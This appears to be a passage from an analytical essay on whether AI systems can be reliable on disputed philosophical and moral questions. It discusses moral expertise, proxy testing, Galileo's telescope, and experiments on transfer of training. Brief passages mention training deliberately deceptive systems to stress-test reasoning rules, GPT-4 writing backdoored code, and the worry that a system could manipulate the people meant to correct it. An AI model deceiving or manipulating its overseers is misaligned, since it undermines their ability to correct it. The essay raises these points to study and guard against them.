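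Agreement among philosophers can also reflect fashion. Between the 2009 and 2020 surveys, the most popular view of aesthetic value at comparable departments changed from objective to subjective. Those views exclude each other, so the more popular one was wrong in at least one of those years. Philosophers who answered both surveys mostly changed their views very little, so part of the change probably came from new people entering the profession. Bourget and Chalmers say it isn't clear whether philosophy tends to converge to the truth, and they don't offer their results as a guide to the truth.

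### Moral experts and weather forecasters

We can find out which weather forecasters are reliable by waiting to see whether it rains. The philosopher Sarah McGrath argued in 2008 that we can't test moral experts in a similar way. As Sherman (2014) explains in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, McGrath thought we lack an "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy" on who gets moral questions right. Long study of these questions hasn't made philosophers agree about them either. McGrath allowed that some people may be much better than others at answering them, but she thought nobody can identify these experts, including the experts themselves.

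She concluded that our controversial moral beliefs aren't knowledge, because we have no more reason to suspect that the people who disagree with us are mistaken than that we are. Cholbi argues that even what makes someone a moral expert depends on moral theory. A utilitarian and a Kantian choosing a panel of experts might well pick different people, and each would think the other's panel unreliable.

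Sherman replies that we can sometimes tell which side in a moral dispute is more likely to be wrong. Nathan King had challenged McGrath with the example of the abolitionists, who knew that many defenders of slavery had money at stake. McGrath accepted that this gave the abolitionists good reason to think their own judgement was better. Nobody had independently checked whether financial interests distort moral judgement, but people knew that they distort judgement on other matters and could reasonably expect the same here. False factual beliefs are another warning sign, and defenders of slavery relied on claims about race that we now know to be false.

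McGrath still doubted that anyone could point to a current controversy in which one side so clearly depends on bias, false information or bad arguments. Sherman tries to identify one, arguing that supporters of same-sex marriage and of equality between men and women can reasonably think themselves better placed than their opponents. Following his argument, a designer could look for similar sources of distortion in an AI system. If a company that sells insect protein had trained a system to answer questions about the moral standing of insects, the designer would have good reason to distrust it. But if she found no distortion of this kind, she would have ruled out only the faults she knew how to look for.

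These difficulties may also explain why people are comfortable following a doctor's advice but uneasy about simply accepting someone else's moral views. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains the unease by comparing it to our reluctance to defer to someone no more likely to be right than we are. If that explanation is correct, people might reasonably defer to an AI system on moral questions once they had evidence that it was more reliable than they were.

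### Tests of AI systems

A test of an AI system on philosophical material may measure whether its answers are true, whether they match experts' answers, or how good its arguments seem to readers. A system can do well on one measure and badly on another.

*A Dataset of Questions on Decision-Theoretic Reasoning in Newcomb-like Problems* (2024), by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues, separates questions with undisputed answers from questions on which decision theorists disagree. In a Newcomb-like problem, a person's choice is evidence about something it doesn't cause, as when she deals with someone who reasons exactly as she does. The undisputed questions, such as what a particular theory recommends in a given case, test whether a model answers correctly, while the disputed ones ask for a verdict and measure only the model's attitudes.

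The models tested came from several companies and differed considerably in their attitudes. Those that did better on the undisputed questions tended to favour evidential decision theory more. That theory recommends the choice that would be the best news about the outcome, which in Newcomb's problem means taking one box.

Those models are now old, but the result still illustrates how hard it is to interpret attitudes. The more capable models leaned towards the view that most decision theorists reject. Perhaps they were better at seeing which arguments are sound. They may also have learned more from online discussions in which one-boxing is popular, or their training may have favoured cooperative answers. We can't determine which explanation is right from their scores on the undisputed questions.

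An evaluator could instead mark answers to disputed questions against the majority view of experts, but the mark would depend on the choice of experts. In ethics, an answer key based on everyone who took the PhilPapers Survey would count virtue ethics as correct and deontology as wrong, while one based on normative ethicists at leading departments would do the opposite. On Newcomb's problem the two groups favour the same answer, but according to the commentary, the key would be wrong.

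Researchers have also tested whether a model can write like a particular philosopher. For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser trained GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett. They put ten questions to Dennett and to the model, which answered each one four times. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work then tried to pick out his answer from the five. They succeeded 51 per cent of the time, well above the 20 per cent expected from guessing but below the 80 per cent the researchers had predicted. The test measured how closely the model's answers resembled Dennett's, which may themselves be wrong.

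In other tests, people judge the quality of a model's advice. In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues had Americans rate advice on moral dilemmas from GPT-4o and from *The Ethicist*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's *New York Times* column. The participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The correctness ratings measured only what participants thought was correct, so a model that had learned to agree with ordinary American opinion could do very well even where that opinion is mistaken.

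Philosophers would probably be better judges of argument than the general public. Bentham's Bulldog ranks current models above most undergraduates and below doctoral students and professional philosophers. This is his impression from reading the models' answers, and it is about their skill at philosophy, which, as with Parfit, doesn't guarantee true conclusions.

A designer can find some errors without experts or an answer key. Suppose she gives a system 100 pairs of moral questions, where the questions in each pair differ only in wording, and it contradicts itself on 20 pairs. At least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong, so at least 20 of its 200 answers are wrong, or 10 per cent. If *d* is the fraction of pairs on which a system contradicts itself, then

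error rate ≥ *d*/2.

Consistency tests provide direct evidence of reliability on open questions without assuming a moral theory. But they can only count against a system, since a biased system can be perfectly consistent.

### If the right answers depend partly on us

So far, a reliable system has meant one that usually gives true answers. Carlsmith thinks that some philosophical questions, especially in ethics, may have no objectively correct answer. He regards much of philosophy as extending concepts to unfamiliar cases. For example, people have clear views about honesty with friends, but it is less obvious what honesty requires of a machine that can predict exactly how its listener will react to each phrasing.

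Carlsmith's example is whether it is wrong to use pigs in medical experiments. People could extend their existing moral practices to this case in several ways, and perhaps none is uniquely correct. They might still want an AI system to extend them in the way they would choose themselves after thinking it over. Carlsmith calls this human-like philosophy, and he leaves open whether it is also correct in some absolute sense. Philosophers disagree about that, with 62 per cent in the survey favouring moral realism and 26 per cent anti-realism.

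On this view, to say that a system is reliable we would have to say whose reflection counts. For a person or group *P*, the earlier measure *R*(*f*, *D*) would become

*R*ₚ(*f*, *D*) = the probability that *f* gives the answer *P* would endorse on reflection to a question drawn from *D*.

Carlsmith accepts that people might endorse different answers even after reflection, so a system could be reliable for one person and unreliable for another.

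On this view, if one philosopher would conclude on full reflection that experimenting on pigs is wrong, and another that it is permissible, each may be right by his own standard. The limit on average accuracy then wouldn't apply, because it assumes that their answers can't both be right. Either philosopher could still be wrong about where his own reflection would lead, but a 50–50 split in a survey couldn't show this.

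Reliability might be easier to measure if moral truths depend on what we would value under certain conditions. Bentham's Bulldog argues that such truths would be facts about us that an AI system could discover. A designer could ask a hundred people moral questions about pigs, give them a year to study the arguments, and compare their final views with the system's predictions. But a year may not be enough, and people's conclusions may depend on which arguments they hear first. If the system had supplied the arguments, it might have helped produce the views it predicted. Someone would also have to decide what counts as good reflection, which is another contested philosophical question.

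Carlsmith doubts that checking would work as well as this proposal suggests. Forecasters can practise on short-range predictions and learn from the results, but ethics offers no such feedback. People can observe where opinion settles, but he doesn't think a view is right just because opinion settles on it.

He also distinguishes between a system's capability to do human-like philosophy and its disposition to do it. A very advanced system could probably predict how people would extend the idea of manipulation to a new case, but it might not act on that prediction. Asking the system what people would conclude about a case tests its capability. To test its disposition, a designer would have to observe what it does when it faces such a case itself. Reliabilism requires both, because a process is reliable only if its actual outputs are mostly right.

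### Is beating human philosophers enough?

Human philosophers are a low benchmark on disputed questions. If the average philosopher were right about 35 per cent of them and a system about 45 per cent, the system would be clearly better but still wrong more often than right. Whether to use it would depend on the alternatives. A hospital ethics board that had to decide today might reasonably prefer it to an average philosopher. If the board could wait, or choose a course acceptable on several moral views, it might do better to follow neither.

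The number of people who rely on a system also matters. If a thousand hospitals each consult a different philosopher, some will get bad advice, but the philosophers will make different mistakes and can criticise one another. If all thousand use the same system, they may all make the same mistake, with fewer people inclined to notice it. A system could therefore be more accurate than the average philosopher and still leave society less able to correct errors.

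Bentham's Bulldog thinks AI systems somewhat better at philosophy than the best humans would make sensible decisions, and that this would be better than leaving decisions to people. But he expects they would probably still lose most of the future's potential value, because avoiding that loss would require right answers to several very hard questions on which philosophers are far from agreeing. He gives about 60 per cent odds that the world could in principle build systems that find the right answers to important moral questions.

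Carlsmith sets a lower requirement for most purposes. People often get philosophical questions wrong, usually without disaster. Mistakes are catastrophic only if they put us permanently on the wrong path, so a system can be wrong quite often if it leaves people able to correct it. Manipulation worries him more, because a system that gets that concept wrong could influence the people who are supposed to correct it. Some cases may be too complicated for a person to understand, or the system's description of them may determine the person's judgment. Even if people could verify that a system classified familiar cases of manipulation better than any philosopher, its users would also be relying on it in cases they couldn't check.

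## Testing on questions with checkable answers and trusting on open ones

When a device has worked in conditions engineers can test, they often rely on it in conditions they can't. Carl Shulman proposed something similar for AI systems and philosophy in a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The host, Rob Wiblin, said it was hard to see what feedback could train a system to answer a question like "What is the good?" Shulman suggested finding out which rules of reasoning work best on checkable questions and then having systems apply them to open ones. The checkable questions form a proxy domain, a field in which people test a system because they can't check its answers to the questions that interest them.

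### Shulman's proposal

Shulman builds on constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic developed. Developers write rules in ordinary language, for example that a system should choose the less offensive of two responses. A model, instead of people, then judges which responses fit the rules better, and developers use its judgements to train the system. Shulman would use the same method to teach systems how to reason, by training them to follow a written set of reasoning rules called an epistemic constitution.

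His plan goes roughly as follows.

1. Developers train systems to follow different sets of reasoning rules.
2. They score the systems on questions whose answers people can find out.
3. They choose a set of rules that does well and is as small and simple as possible.
4. They try to train a system to deceive people while obeying the rules, and strengthen the rules if it succeeds.
5. They have systems apply the rules to harder questions, and check this step by asking them to predict past discoveries from earlier evidence.

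Shulman's rules include asking whether you would draw the same conclusion if the political interests at stake were reversed, and stating a hypothesis before running the study. He has some evidence that such rules matter. He estimates that only about half of the findings in prestigious scientific journals hold up when other researchers repeat the studies. Some journals now publish Registered Reports, which they accept or reject before anyone knows the results, and he says the findings in these reports hold up about as well as they should.

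If the rules are few and simple enough to fit on a page, they can't contain the answers to every test question. A petabyte of rules could, and a system that followed them would get a perfect score without being able to reason.

Trying to train a deceptive system tests how strong the rules are. Ideally, an honest system could follow the rules easily, but even a superintelligent one could not deceive anyone while following them. In an early experiment that Shulman mentions, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4 write programs with hidden backdoors. The procedures it tried for keeping the backdoors out worked only partly.

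Shulman asks whether a system with only the data of 1900 could forecast quantum mechanics. This question is more like philosophy than arithmetic is, because the evidence at the time didn't settle it. But there are few such tests, and they aren't independent. If developers train a system on the right answer about quantum mechanics, they also reveal part of the answer about nuclear weapons. They could get far more data by asking what will happen to each of a million workers next year, but those questions are less like philosophy. Shulman therefore expects forecasts about large historical changes to be more useful for checking a system's reasoning than for developing it.

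He claims only that such systems would handle hard questions better than people do now, probably much better. He also assumes that developers have solved other alignment problems, so that a system really follows its constitution.

Shulman was reluctant to name a current controversy that AI might settle, but he gave historical examples. People who wanted to keep women out of certain professions argued that women didn't want to enter them, but if that were true, there would have been no need to keep them out. They also made false predictions about the harm that reform would do. A system with good rules could expose such mistakes, and this is the most convincing part of the proposal, because the mistakes concern facts and logic. It could also expose false claims about insect nervous systems, though that wouldn't settle whether insects have moral standing.

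Bentham's Bulldog restated the proposal in a 2026 guest post for Forethought, calling it arguably the most promising plan for AI philosophy. In his version, developers train several superintelligent systems whose constitutions differ on philosophical method. The systems might differ, for example, in how much weight they give to intuitions versus simplicity, or to intuitions about general principles versus particular cases. Developers would see which system did best in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then ask it open questions and trust its answers. He admits that the best way to reason about verifiable matters might not be the best way to reason about others. Success in science, for instance, may come mostly from finding simple theories that fit the data. But he thinks the plan gets people about as close to the right answers as they can get. Even if he is right,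 that may not be close enough to justify trusting the system's answers.

### Galileo's telescope

Galileo tested his telescope on earthly objects before he asked people to believe what it showed in the sky. *Against Method* (Feyerabend 1975) quotes an account of a demonstration in Rome in April 1611. From a hilltop, the party counted the windows of a palace sixteen miles away and read an inscription at least two miles away, down to the full stops between the letters. Anyone who doubted the telescope could go to the palace and check the count.

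Feyerabend accepted that the telescope worked on earth but called its use on the stars "an entirely different matter". Many of Galileo's contemporaries believed that heavenly bodies consisted of different materials from earthly ones and obeyed different laws, so they had reason to doubt that the telescope would work the same way on both. Knowing what buildings looked like up close also helped them ignore distortions and coloured fringes in the image, but nobody had seen a star up close. The first telescopic observations of the sky were indistinct and contradictory. Galileo couldn't appeal to optical theory either. He claimed to have built the telescope through a deep study of refraction, but he had probably worked by trial and error, since he was still trying to get a copy of Kepler's book on optics more than six months after publishing his observations.

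Philip Kitcher (2001), in *Real Realism*, uses the telescope to argue that people can extend their ordinary ways of knowing about everyday objects to things they can't observe. He calls this the Galilean strategy. (Suárez (2009), in *Scientific Realism, the Galilean Strategy, and Representation*, accepts the strategy while rejecting other parts of Kitcher's view.) Magnus (2003), in *Success, Truth, and the Galilean Strategy*, sets it out as an argument with two premises:

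- The method gives correct answers up to and along the vague boundary between matters that people can check without it and matters that they can't.
- The prevailing reasons for thinking that this boundary affects the method's reliability are mistaken.

The conclusion is that the method also gives correct answers beyond the boundary. Galileo could support the first premise with cases on the boundary. Only sharp-eyed people could make out certain fine details in the sky and on buildings with the naked eye, but anyone could see them through the telescope. He supported the second premise by listing changes in the heavens, which his opponents believed never changed. Kitcher says Galileo had to make the difference between earth and sky seem as irrelevant as the difference between London and Venice.

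A sceptic may still ask why the method's success should carry over. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen points out that someone who sees a tree reflected in water can turn and look at the tree, whereas someone looking through a microscope can only assume that the image corresponds to the object in a similar way. Magnus thinks it reasonable to demand a third premise, that there is some significant positive reason to expect the success to carry over. People had positive reasons to think that the difference between London and Venice didn't matter to optics, rather than merely having no reason to think it did. With an instrument, part of the reason to expect continued success is that the glass is the same wherever someone points it. Galileo also distributed telescopes to other people, and their observations of the sky became more and more consistent.

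Feyerabend is therefore right that successful tests of the telescope on palaces were not enough to justify trusting it on the stars. Galileo also needed the overlap with naked-eye observation, the evidence against a separate celestial realm, and the agreement among observers. Even then he was taking a risk. Newtonian mechanics also passed its tests at everyday speeds, yet it fails near the speed of light. We may find Galileo's argument more convincing because we know he was right.

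Jalloh (2024), in *Calibrating The Theory of Model Mediated Measurement*, discusses this risk for measuring instruments. Scientists calibrate a new instrument against an old one over the range that both can measure, and then use the new one outside that range. Even if the two agree within the shared range, the new one may develop a systematic error outside it, or may not measure the same quantity at all. Jalloh argues that physicists have a partial independent check, because measurements with different dimensions, such as a mass and a force, can't be of the same quantity.

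Philosophers have no similar check, and an AI system could easily learn to track the wrong thing. It might learn to predict what well-informed people will come to believe rather than what is true. In mathematics or weather forecasting, the two are almost the same. On open questions they may be very different, and scores on checkable questions wouldn't show which one the system had learned to predict.

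A designer can find some cases near the boundary between checkable and open questions. For example, whether matter consists of atoms was once a philosophical question, but experiments had settled it by about 1910. The difference that Galileo's critics believed in between earth and sky turned out not to exist, but checkable and open questions do differ in whether anyone can find and correct mistakes. This probably affects how well people and machines learn to answer them, so the designer still has reason to think the boundary matters.

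A single network produces all of an AI system's answers, but this also gives less reason to generalize from tested cases than using a single telescope does. A telescope bends light in the same way wherever the light comes from, while a network may have learned one procedure for physics problems and quite another for moral questions. Magnus makes a related objection to Kitcher, who also used the Galilean strategy to argue that successful scientific theories are true. Theories aren't made of a common material, or of any material at all, so their composition gives no reason to expect them all to behave alike.

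### Calibrating intuitions

Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, describes prediction as projecting what we know onto unknown territory. The surer we are of our observations and of the pattern we have found in them, the more convincing the projection is. Irikefe, in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, explains how Cummins used the telescope to attack philosophers' reliance on intuition. When Galileo's critics asked whether the mountains on the moon were artefacts of the telescope, the proper response was to point it at something of known size and shape. Philosophers can't check their intuitions this way. To calibrate intuitions about justice, for example, they would need correct answers that didn't come from anyone's intuitions. A complete theory of justice might supply them, but then philosophers could consult the theory instead, so Cummins concluded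 that intuition "can be calibrated only when it is not needed".

Irikefe replies that this standard is too strict, because eyesight would also fail it. An eye specialist relies on her own eyes to test a patient's. Galileo didn't meet the standard either, because people knew the sizes and shapes of his test objects by looking at them.

In *Intuition & Calibration*, Weinberg, Crowley and colleagues (2012) propose a more lenient standard, extrapolative calibration. It requires correct answers for only part of a subject, together with a theory of the instrument that explains why accuracy on that part should extend to the rest. They think philosophers may one day calibrate intuitions in this way but have no good means yet. Everyday judgements, such as that an action is cruel, are fairly secure, but philosophers lack a theory that would justify similar confidence in most of the intuitions they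 use.

Irikefe believes they have one. On this view, people classify imaginary cases with the abilities they use every day. Someone who can tell whether her neighbour knows that his car is missing can also tell whether a character in a thought experiment has knowledge. Human beings didn't evolve to do philosophy, so it would be surprising if they had a special faculty for it. Irikefe recommends relying on cases that could easily happen, and for those the argument is plausible. It is less convincing for questions about the moral standing of insects, which require more than sorting familiar situations.

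The theory doesn't extend to AI systems either, because it is about human abilities. A language model may judge neighbours using what it learned from novels, and judge thought experiments using what it learned from philosophy papers. Shulman's checkable questions give a designer correct answers for part of the subject, but the designer still needs a theory of the model's abilities.

### Two reasoners with the same score

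Suppose a designer's system is either *G*, a generally truth-tracking reasoner that is also reliable on open questions, or *N*, a narrow one that is reliable only where people have been able to check its answers. As with Roxanne's fuel gauge, a test result changes the odds between them only if the likelihood ratio, P(result | *G*) / P(result | *N*), differs from 1.

If both kinds answer 90 per cent of proxy questions correctly, each correct answer multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.9 = 1 and each wrong one by 0.1/0.1 = 1, so the odds stay the same however many questions she asks.

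The proxy tests still help her rule out systems that are bad at everything. If she began by giving *G* and *N* a 10 per cent chance each, and a system that merely guesses an 80 per cent chance, a long run of good results would raise the probability of *G* to nearly 50 per cent, but more tests of this kind could not raise it above 50.

She needs questions on which *G* and *N* would perform differently, and settled philosophical questions may be suitable. Suppose that *G* gets 80 per cent of these right and *N* gets 50 per cent. Ten independent successes would multiply the odds by

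(0.8 / 0.5)¹⁰ = 1.6¹⁰ ≈ 110.

Starting from even odds, she would now think *G* about 110 times as likely as *N*. If she had started at 100 to 1 against *G*, she would end up roughly undecided.

But even *G* has only about an 11 per cent chance of getting all ten right. Eight out of ten would be more typical. A wrong answer multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so eight right and two wrong would multiply them by 1.6⁸ × 0.4² ≈ 6.9, which is useful but far from conclusive. The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent. If the ten questions were one question in different words, getting all of them right might multiply the odds by little more than 1.6.

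A worse problem arises if the answers were in the training data. Any large language model has probably been trained on text saying that philosophers gave up logical positivism. *G* and *N* would then be equally likely to repeat the accepted answer, so the odds wouldn't change.

A developer could try to avoid this by training a model only on texts from before a dispute ended. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published two short counterexamples to the theory that knowledge is justified true belief, and most philosophers accepted them. A model trained only on texts from before 1963 could be asked to evaluate the theory, and it would be impressive if it found the flaw by itself. (Bertrand Russell had described a similar case in 1948, so the developer would have to choose the texts carefully.) But philosophy has few cases as clear as this, and our main evidence that they are settled is that philosophers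 agree about them. A system that was merely good at predicting which arguments philosophers would accept might do as well on this test as *G*.

### Tied constitutions

The plan also requires developers to choose among constitutions. Suppose that three of them score 91, 90 and 90 per cent on the same 1,000 checkable questions. The results for the leader and one of its rivals might break down like this:

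| Result | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| both right | 855 |
| only the leader right | 55 |
| only the rival right | 45 |
| both wrong | 45 |

If the two were equally good, the 100 questions that only one got right would be like tosses of a fair coin. Such a coin comes up heads at least 55 times in 100 about 18 per cent of the time, so the leader may have been lucky. If its advantage of one percentage point were real, the designer would need about 8,000 questions for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual level of statistical significance. Luck matters more when she tests more constitutions. If she tested fifty that were all really 90 per cent accurate, and their errors were independent, the best would score about 92 per cent on average.

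She then asks the three systems whether insects have moral standing. The leader, whose constitution favours simple principles, concludes that suffering matters wherever it occurs, so insects that can suffer have moral standing. One rival gives more weight to common intuitions about particular cases and concludes that insects have none. The other gives simple principles and intuitions equal weight and is undecided. If the designer trusts the leader, her belief about insects depends on a margin of ten questions, perhaps about chemistry or the weather.

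A larger test might not help. Suppose two constitutions differ only in how much weight they give to moral intuitions. This difference has no effect on answers about chemistry, so the two would be tied however many chemistry questions she asked. Shulman's preference for the smallest successful set of rules would break the tie by removing the rule about moral intuitions, since it adds nothing to the score. When the system answered moral questions, it would then treat moral intuitions according to habits from the rest of its training, which nobody had written down or chosen.

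Bentham's Bulldog suggests combining the views of the systems with the best constitutions, so that one system's peculiarities don't determine the answer. That is better than trusting only the top-scoring system, which may have come first by luck. But the combined view would depend on how many constitutions of each type the designer happened to include, and errors common to all of them would remain. The designer may learn more from the disagreement between the systems, which shows that her tests haven't settled the question about insects. She could tell her users that instead of giving them an average.

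### Inference and starting intuitions

Systems may also disagree about ethics because they start from different intuitions, even if they reason in the same way. Tests on checkable questions can measure conditional reliability, the tendency to reach true conclusions from true premises, but they may reveal little about whether a system's moral premises are true. Events don't expose false moral intuitions the way they often expose a forecaster's bad hunches.

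Two systems could reason identically but start from different intuitions about pain. Suppose one starts from the intuition that pain is equally bad in any creature, and the other from the intuition that it is much worse in creatures that can reflect on their lives. They would prove the same theorems and make the same weather forecasts, but give opposite advice about how to treat pigs. If there is a correct answer about how bad pain is in different creatures, at least one system is wrong, but the designer couldn't tell which from their proofs and forecasts.

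Bentham's Bulldog recognises this problem but replies that the training that makes a system superintelligent may also make its intuitions generally accurate by removing common biases. For example, people often neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture large numbers. Developers could test for this bias on checkable questions, and removing it would probably improve a system's moral judgement too. But a system that understands large numbers perfectly still needs a view on whether many mild headaches could be worse than one death. Bentham's Bulldog also expects AI systems to pick up many human intuitions from their training data, and these could include mistakes that don't come from any known bias.

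His comparison with evolution offers more general support. Natural selection favoured a broad ability to reason, rather than correct answers to problems like Newcomb's, and people later used that ability for philosophy. Training on checkable questions might produce a similar ability in machines. This is the kind of positive reason that Magnus asks for, and it should make a designer take *G* seriously, but it doesn't establish how reliable *G* would be. Humans are the only philosophers evolution has produced so far, and they disagree too much for most of them to be right about the most disputed questions.

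### Validating a proxy

AI safety researchers face the same difficulty when they train systems for work that people can't easily judge. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish the true task, which developers want a system to perform, from a training proxy, a related task that is easier to train for. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. A system that learned the proxy might come to understand what drives models' behaviour, but if the existing tests measure honesty badly, it may only have learned to predict the results of bad tests. Developers can't directly measure whether its skill has carried over to designing experiments, because they can't reliably evaluate the experiments it designs, which is why they chose a proxy.

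Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to validate a proxy. Developers could learn enough about how AI systems generalise to predict when success on the proxy will carry over, or they could get better at evaluating the true task. Astronomers eventually validated the telescope in both ways. Kepler and his successors explained how lenses form images, and spacecraft have since photographed Jupiter's moons up close.

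Some people expect that training systems on an ever wider range of mostly verifiable tasks will make them good at unverifiable ones too, and models' skill at writing may seem to support this view. Bowkis and colleagues answer that people can judge writing reliably, even if they can't state exact criteria, so developers could train models on those judgements. The same explanation would cover a well-written philosophical essay, because readers are good at telling whether its prose is clear. Training on their opinions could improve the prose without making the conclusions any more likely to be true.

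A proxy also has to remain a good guide when people use the system in new circumstances. Bowkis and colleagues worry less about this, partly because developers can keep training a system on data from its use. Such training helps less with open philosophical questions, since users can supply new questions but not verified answers.

Developers can make some progress without a complete theory or a perfect evaluation. Ten settled philosophical questions are a small, imperfect evaluation of the true task. If researchers found that a model used the same internal process to assess moral and mathematical arguments, that would give *G* a little theoretical support. Experiments on transfer between other tasks could provide more.

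Bowkis and colleagues also suggest testing systems on research that people completed after the systems' training data ended, since it contains difficult judgements whose outcomes are now known. A developer could do something similar with philosophy by collecting recent arguments that their authors later withdrew. She would give a model the original papers, without the criticism that changed the authors' minds, and see whether it found the mistakes. She would also have to include sound arguments, because otherwise a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score.

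## What experiments show about transfer from checkable to hard-to-check tasks

To measure transfer, researchers need to score a system both on the kind of task they trained it on and on the kind they hope its skill will carry over to. Nobody can score answers to open philosophical questions, so researchers use substitutes such as conversation, law and machine-learning research. Their results bear on the choice between *G*, the reasoner that is reliable in general, and *N*, which is reliable only where people could check its answers. If skills rarely carried over even between tasks that people can score, a designer should take *N* more seriously.

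### From mathematics to conversation

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts many problems, a program compares its final answers with the known ones, and training makes the approaches that succeeded more likely. Conversation has no known correct answers to compare against, so developers instead use a reward model, a second network trained to predict which replies people prefer.

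In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model that had received neither kind of training. They trained copies of it in the same way on 5,000 prompts each, varying only where the prompts came from and what earned a reward. Another language model then judged how well the copies conversed by comparing their replies with a reference model's. All scores below are percentages.

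| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics with checked answers made the model much better at conversation, so the training transferred from a checkable task to one without an answer key. But more training of this kind didn't bring further improvement. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many fields, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval, about half the score that training on conversation itself produced.

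The size of the transfer also depends on the judge. When Yin and colleagues replaced their first judge with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the AlpacaEval score of the model trained on checked mathematics fell from 29.9 to 8.9 and the score of the model trained on conversation fell from 61.2 to 21.9, though their order stayed the same.

Both judges rated replies by how much they liked them, not by whether the replies were true. This also favored the models trained on conversation, because their reward was also based on what readers like.

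Transfer in the other direction is more encouraging. The model trained on conversation did almost as well at mathematics as the one trained on checked answers, although it never saw a reference answer. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may capture some of what makes an answer correct. People can often find out which of two answers about arithmetic or history is right, but they may have only their opinions when comparing answers to philosophical questions about insects. This makes it less clear that philosophers' preferences would similarly contain some information about philosophical truth.

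Training on only a thousand conversation prompts raised the mathematics score from 71.6 to 76.4, more than half of the full gain. So few prompts can hardly have taught the model much mathematics, which means the training probably brought out abilities it already had from reading. Training on checkable questions might therefore improve a model's philosophy only if the model had already picked up some philosophical ability from reading.

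More training on checkable questions can also do harm. When Yin and colleagues trained the conversation-trained model further on mathematics, its mathematics score rose from 79.2 to 80.4, but its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2. Its score on Arena-Hard, which also tests conversation, rose slightly, so it is unclear whether the model became worse at conversation overall.

### From mathematics to law and medicine

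In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found much less transfer. They used 16 tests, covering mathematics, code, medicine, law, finance and fact-checking, to compare 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by about 2.9 percentage points on the kinds of task a model had trained on and fell by about 3.2 points on other kinds. One coding model gained 30 points on code and lost 23 on other tasks.

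Those 18 models differed in many ways besides the subjects they were trained on. To isolate the effect of subject, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each, one copy on mathematics, one on code and one on questions that require wide knowledge. Training on mathematics or code improved performance on the other, but neither helped much with law, finance or medicine, where a reader may have to interpret a long document or weigh conflicting evidence. Training on these less structured subjects improved performance on mathematics and code, but training on one of them carried over poorly to the others.

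This counts against using mathematics as a proxy for ethics, since moral reasoning seems closer to legal interpretation than to algebra. But the legal and medical tests had answer keys, so the experiment shows only what can happen when the style of reasoning changes and the questions remain checkable. A system that moved from mathematics to the moral standing of insects would need a new style of reasoning for questions on which training could not have corrected it.

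The two studies disagree partly because they began with different models. Yin and colleagues mainly used models that had only been trained to predict text, which had a lot of room to improve. Hu and colleagues used only models that could already follow instructions. Early reinforcement learning may teach a model to work through a question before answering, which helps with almost any task, while later training may teach it more about particular subjects.

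Some of Yin and colleagues' own results also fit the more pessimistic view. Training on checked mathematics left the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, unchanged at 43.4 per cent. Training on checked questions from many fields lowered the score to 38.9 per cent, though the difference is only about nine questions.

Neither study tested philosophical ability, and both used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Larger models might transfer their skills more widely. The experiments give good reason not to assume that transfer happens automatically, but a designer can't use them to predict how much to expect from her own system.

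### Weak teachers and strong students

People who train an AI system to do philosophy may eventually be worse at it than the system is. Burns and colleagues (2023), at OpenAI, studied a version of this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a small model in place of the human trainer. They trained the small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels, including the incorrect ones. Then they scored the larger model's answers against the correct ones.

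The larger model usually did better than its teacher. When GPT-4 learned from a model about as capable as GPT-2, and the researchers used a method that encouraged it to trust its own confident answers, it performed at close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. Burns and colleagues measured such improvements by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

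The ceiling is the score the student would reach if it trained on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student scores 75 and the ceiling is 90, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher's score and the ceiling.

More recently, Wen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search for better ways to train a strong model using supervision from a weak one, and reported that the agents outperformed a limited human baseline. The agents could make progress because every attempt received a score. Bowkis and colleagues expect that agents will eventually design the scoring measures as well as optimise for them. Any flaw in a measure would then affect all the research that relied on it.

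This work supports the hope that a system could become a better philosopher than the people who rate its essays. But calculating any of the three numbers in the formula requires correct answers, so on the question of insects a designer couldn't work out how much of the gap her system had recovered, if any. The comparison between small models and human teachers may also be misleading. A student can ignore its teacher's mistakes more easily if they look random, but human mistakes in ethics may follow a pattern, and a model could easily learn that pattern from the books it has read.

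Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments on tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't. In philosophy, a designer could ask people with no training in logic to rate difficult arguments about possibility and necessity, train a system on their ratings, and have logicians mark the results. That would measure how well a system can avoid its raters' mistakes in at least one area of philosophy.

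### One general ability?

Models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks. A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73. It was 0.79 for tests of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for tests of different kinds. (A later passage in Epoch's analysis swaps the last two figures, probably by mistake.)

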